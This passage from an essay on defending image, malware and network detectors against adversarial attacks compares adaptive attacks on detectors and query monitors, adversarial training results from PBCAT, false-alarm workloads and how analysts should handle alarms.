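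*Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that, at the same 5% false positive rate, attacks aimed directly at its new detector succeeded much less often than attacks on older detectors. But a version trained without the signatures that give the method its name had a higher AUC under adaptive attack than the full version, so it's unclear how much the main idea contributed. The tests also used small photographs, which are very different from satellite images of an airfield.

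Monitors that look for repeated queries have had a similar history. In 2023, an adaptive attack got past several of them by making its queries less alike. For example, if a monitor flags any file that is at least 95% identical to an earlier one, the attacker can try to keep every pair of files below 95%. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested a newer monitor against an adaptive attack called OARS. The attack still succeeded, but only by adding a lot of noise to the images, which the paper says defeats the purpose of such an attack.

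That argument holds only if somebody looks at the image. An analyst who reviews only the tiles in which the model found aircraft will never see the noise in a tile the model marked as empty. Noise in a malicious program is even less likely to be noticed, because nobody reads the program's bytes.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Walter and colleagues accept that no defence is unbreakable, so they aim to make an attack require so much money, time and skill that it stops being worthwhile. This approach is more convincing against criminals, who can look for an easier target, than against a state that wants to hide six particular bombers.

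How much harder a detector makes an attack depends on what the attacker has to change. In Carlini and Wagner's digital tests, evading the detector took only a slightly larger change to the pixels, which is almost no extra effort for an intruder with access to the file. A painted pattern, which is already hard to make work from the air, would also have to evade the detector in every light and from every angle. A radar working alongside the camera adds much more difficulty than another calculation on the same picture, because the attacker needs a second, physically different method of deception.

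The other reply is that a detector only needs to prompt a human check. Walter and colleagues take this approach. Their system shows the operator a revised confidence score and doesn't block the contact. A human check should work well when a person can see what the model missed. An analyst can still see a bomber that has a computed pattern on its wing, so could settle the question within minutes. Someone who opens a suspicious program sees far less, and may need a sandbox and several hours.

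Some systems, such as a spacecraft ten metres from another one, can't wait for an operator to check an alarm. Wang and colleagues leave open how the spacecraft should correct its position estimate after an alarm. Quadir reports that Wang regards limiting the harm as the main aim, ahead of detection, and that the team is now trying to make the models more robust.

### Hardening the task model instead

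In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to make models that find people in ordinary photographs more resistant to attack. During training, they added small computed patches to the objects and a faint computed disturbance to the whole picture. They placed the patches where the gradient showed that the model was most sensitive.

They then compared the result with other defences, including several that detect or mask patches. In every case, the attacker had full access to the model and its defence. The scores are average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns cover clothing with computed textures.

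| Defence | No attack | Printed patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AD-YOLO, detects patches | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Jedi, masks suspected patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training with faint disturbances only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The defences that look for patches gave some protection against patches and almost none against textured clothing. PBCAT protected against both, although its training included no such clothing, and it lowered precision on unattacked pictures by less than one point. Training only on square patches did not help, with scores of 35.4, 1.6 and 0.8 against the three attacks.

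The benefit depended on the model's design, and a different type of detector that Li and colleagues trained in the same way scored only 16.8 against the repeating texture. Their tests also used pictures of people taken from the ground, who usually fill far more of the picture than an aircraft does in a satellite image. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to detection, because the other defences had to clean up the picture or ignore the patch automatically and could not refer it to a person.

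For an aircraft finder, adversarial training still looks like the better first defence against computed patterns. A correct answer requires no analyst time, and Li and colleagues used about as much computation to train a hardened model as an ordinary one. But when a hardened model fails, it gives no warning. Adversarial training also doesn't protect against an inflatable bomber, or against an intruder who pastes empty tarmac into the image, whereas a second sensor can sometimes reveal both. In malware detection, adversarial training did well in tests by Gimenez and colleagues, but mainly against attack methods similar to those used in training.

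### The alarm load and what to do with an alarm

Because attacks are rare, most of an attack detector's alarms are likely to be false, as with an intrusion detector. Suppose an aircraft finder processes 50,000 image tiles a day and an opponent manipulates one tile a month. With the 5% false positive rate common in the research, the attack detector would raise 2,500 false alarms a day, or 75,000 for each real attack. Checking each day's false alarms would take 83 hours at two minutes each. A 0.1% rate would produce 50 false alarms a day, which one analyst could check in under two hours.

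An agency could instead run the detector only on the 200 tiles of the most important airfields. Even a 5% false alarm rate would then mean ten false alarms a day, or 20 minutes of work. But one analyst could check all 200 tiles in under seven hours and would see any aircraft a person can recognise, including those whose pattern had also fooled the detector. For a short list of important places, regular human checks may therefore be more useful than an attack detector.

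An analyst who gets an alarm about a satellite image should first count the aircraft by eye, without relying on the model's boxes. If the image looks normal but conflicts with another sensor's data, the analyst should request a new picture from a different satellite and treat the count as unknown until it arrives. Reporting "no aircraft" in the meantime would give the attacker what they wanted. The agency should also keep the original file so investigators can establish whether somebody altered the scene or the image. If they suspect the image, they can check its signature and run the forensic tests for fabricated pictures.

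A mail server can hold a suspicious attachment while a sandbox runs it, since most messages can wait an hour. The operator shouldn't release the file just because the static model gave it a low score, since the attacker may have manipulated that score. The server also shouldn't give the outside sender a detailed reason for the delay, which would help an attacker improve the next version. If repeated queries set off an alarm, the vendor can slow down or suspend the customer's account, then look at what the customer was trying to disguise.

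Network alarms are harder to handle because an intruder who sees the defenders react learns what they have noticed. If nothing valuable is leaving the network, an operator can first compare the traffic with the host logs and ask the account's owner, by telephone rather than email, whether the activity was theirs. If files are leaving or the affected machine controls something dangerous, the operator should disconnect it at once, even though this will alert the intruder. If the detector is retrained on recent traffic, the operator should exclude traffic from the suspicious period until somebody has explained it.
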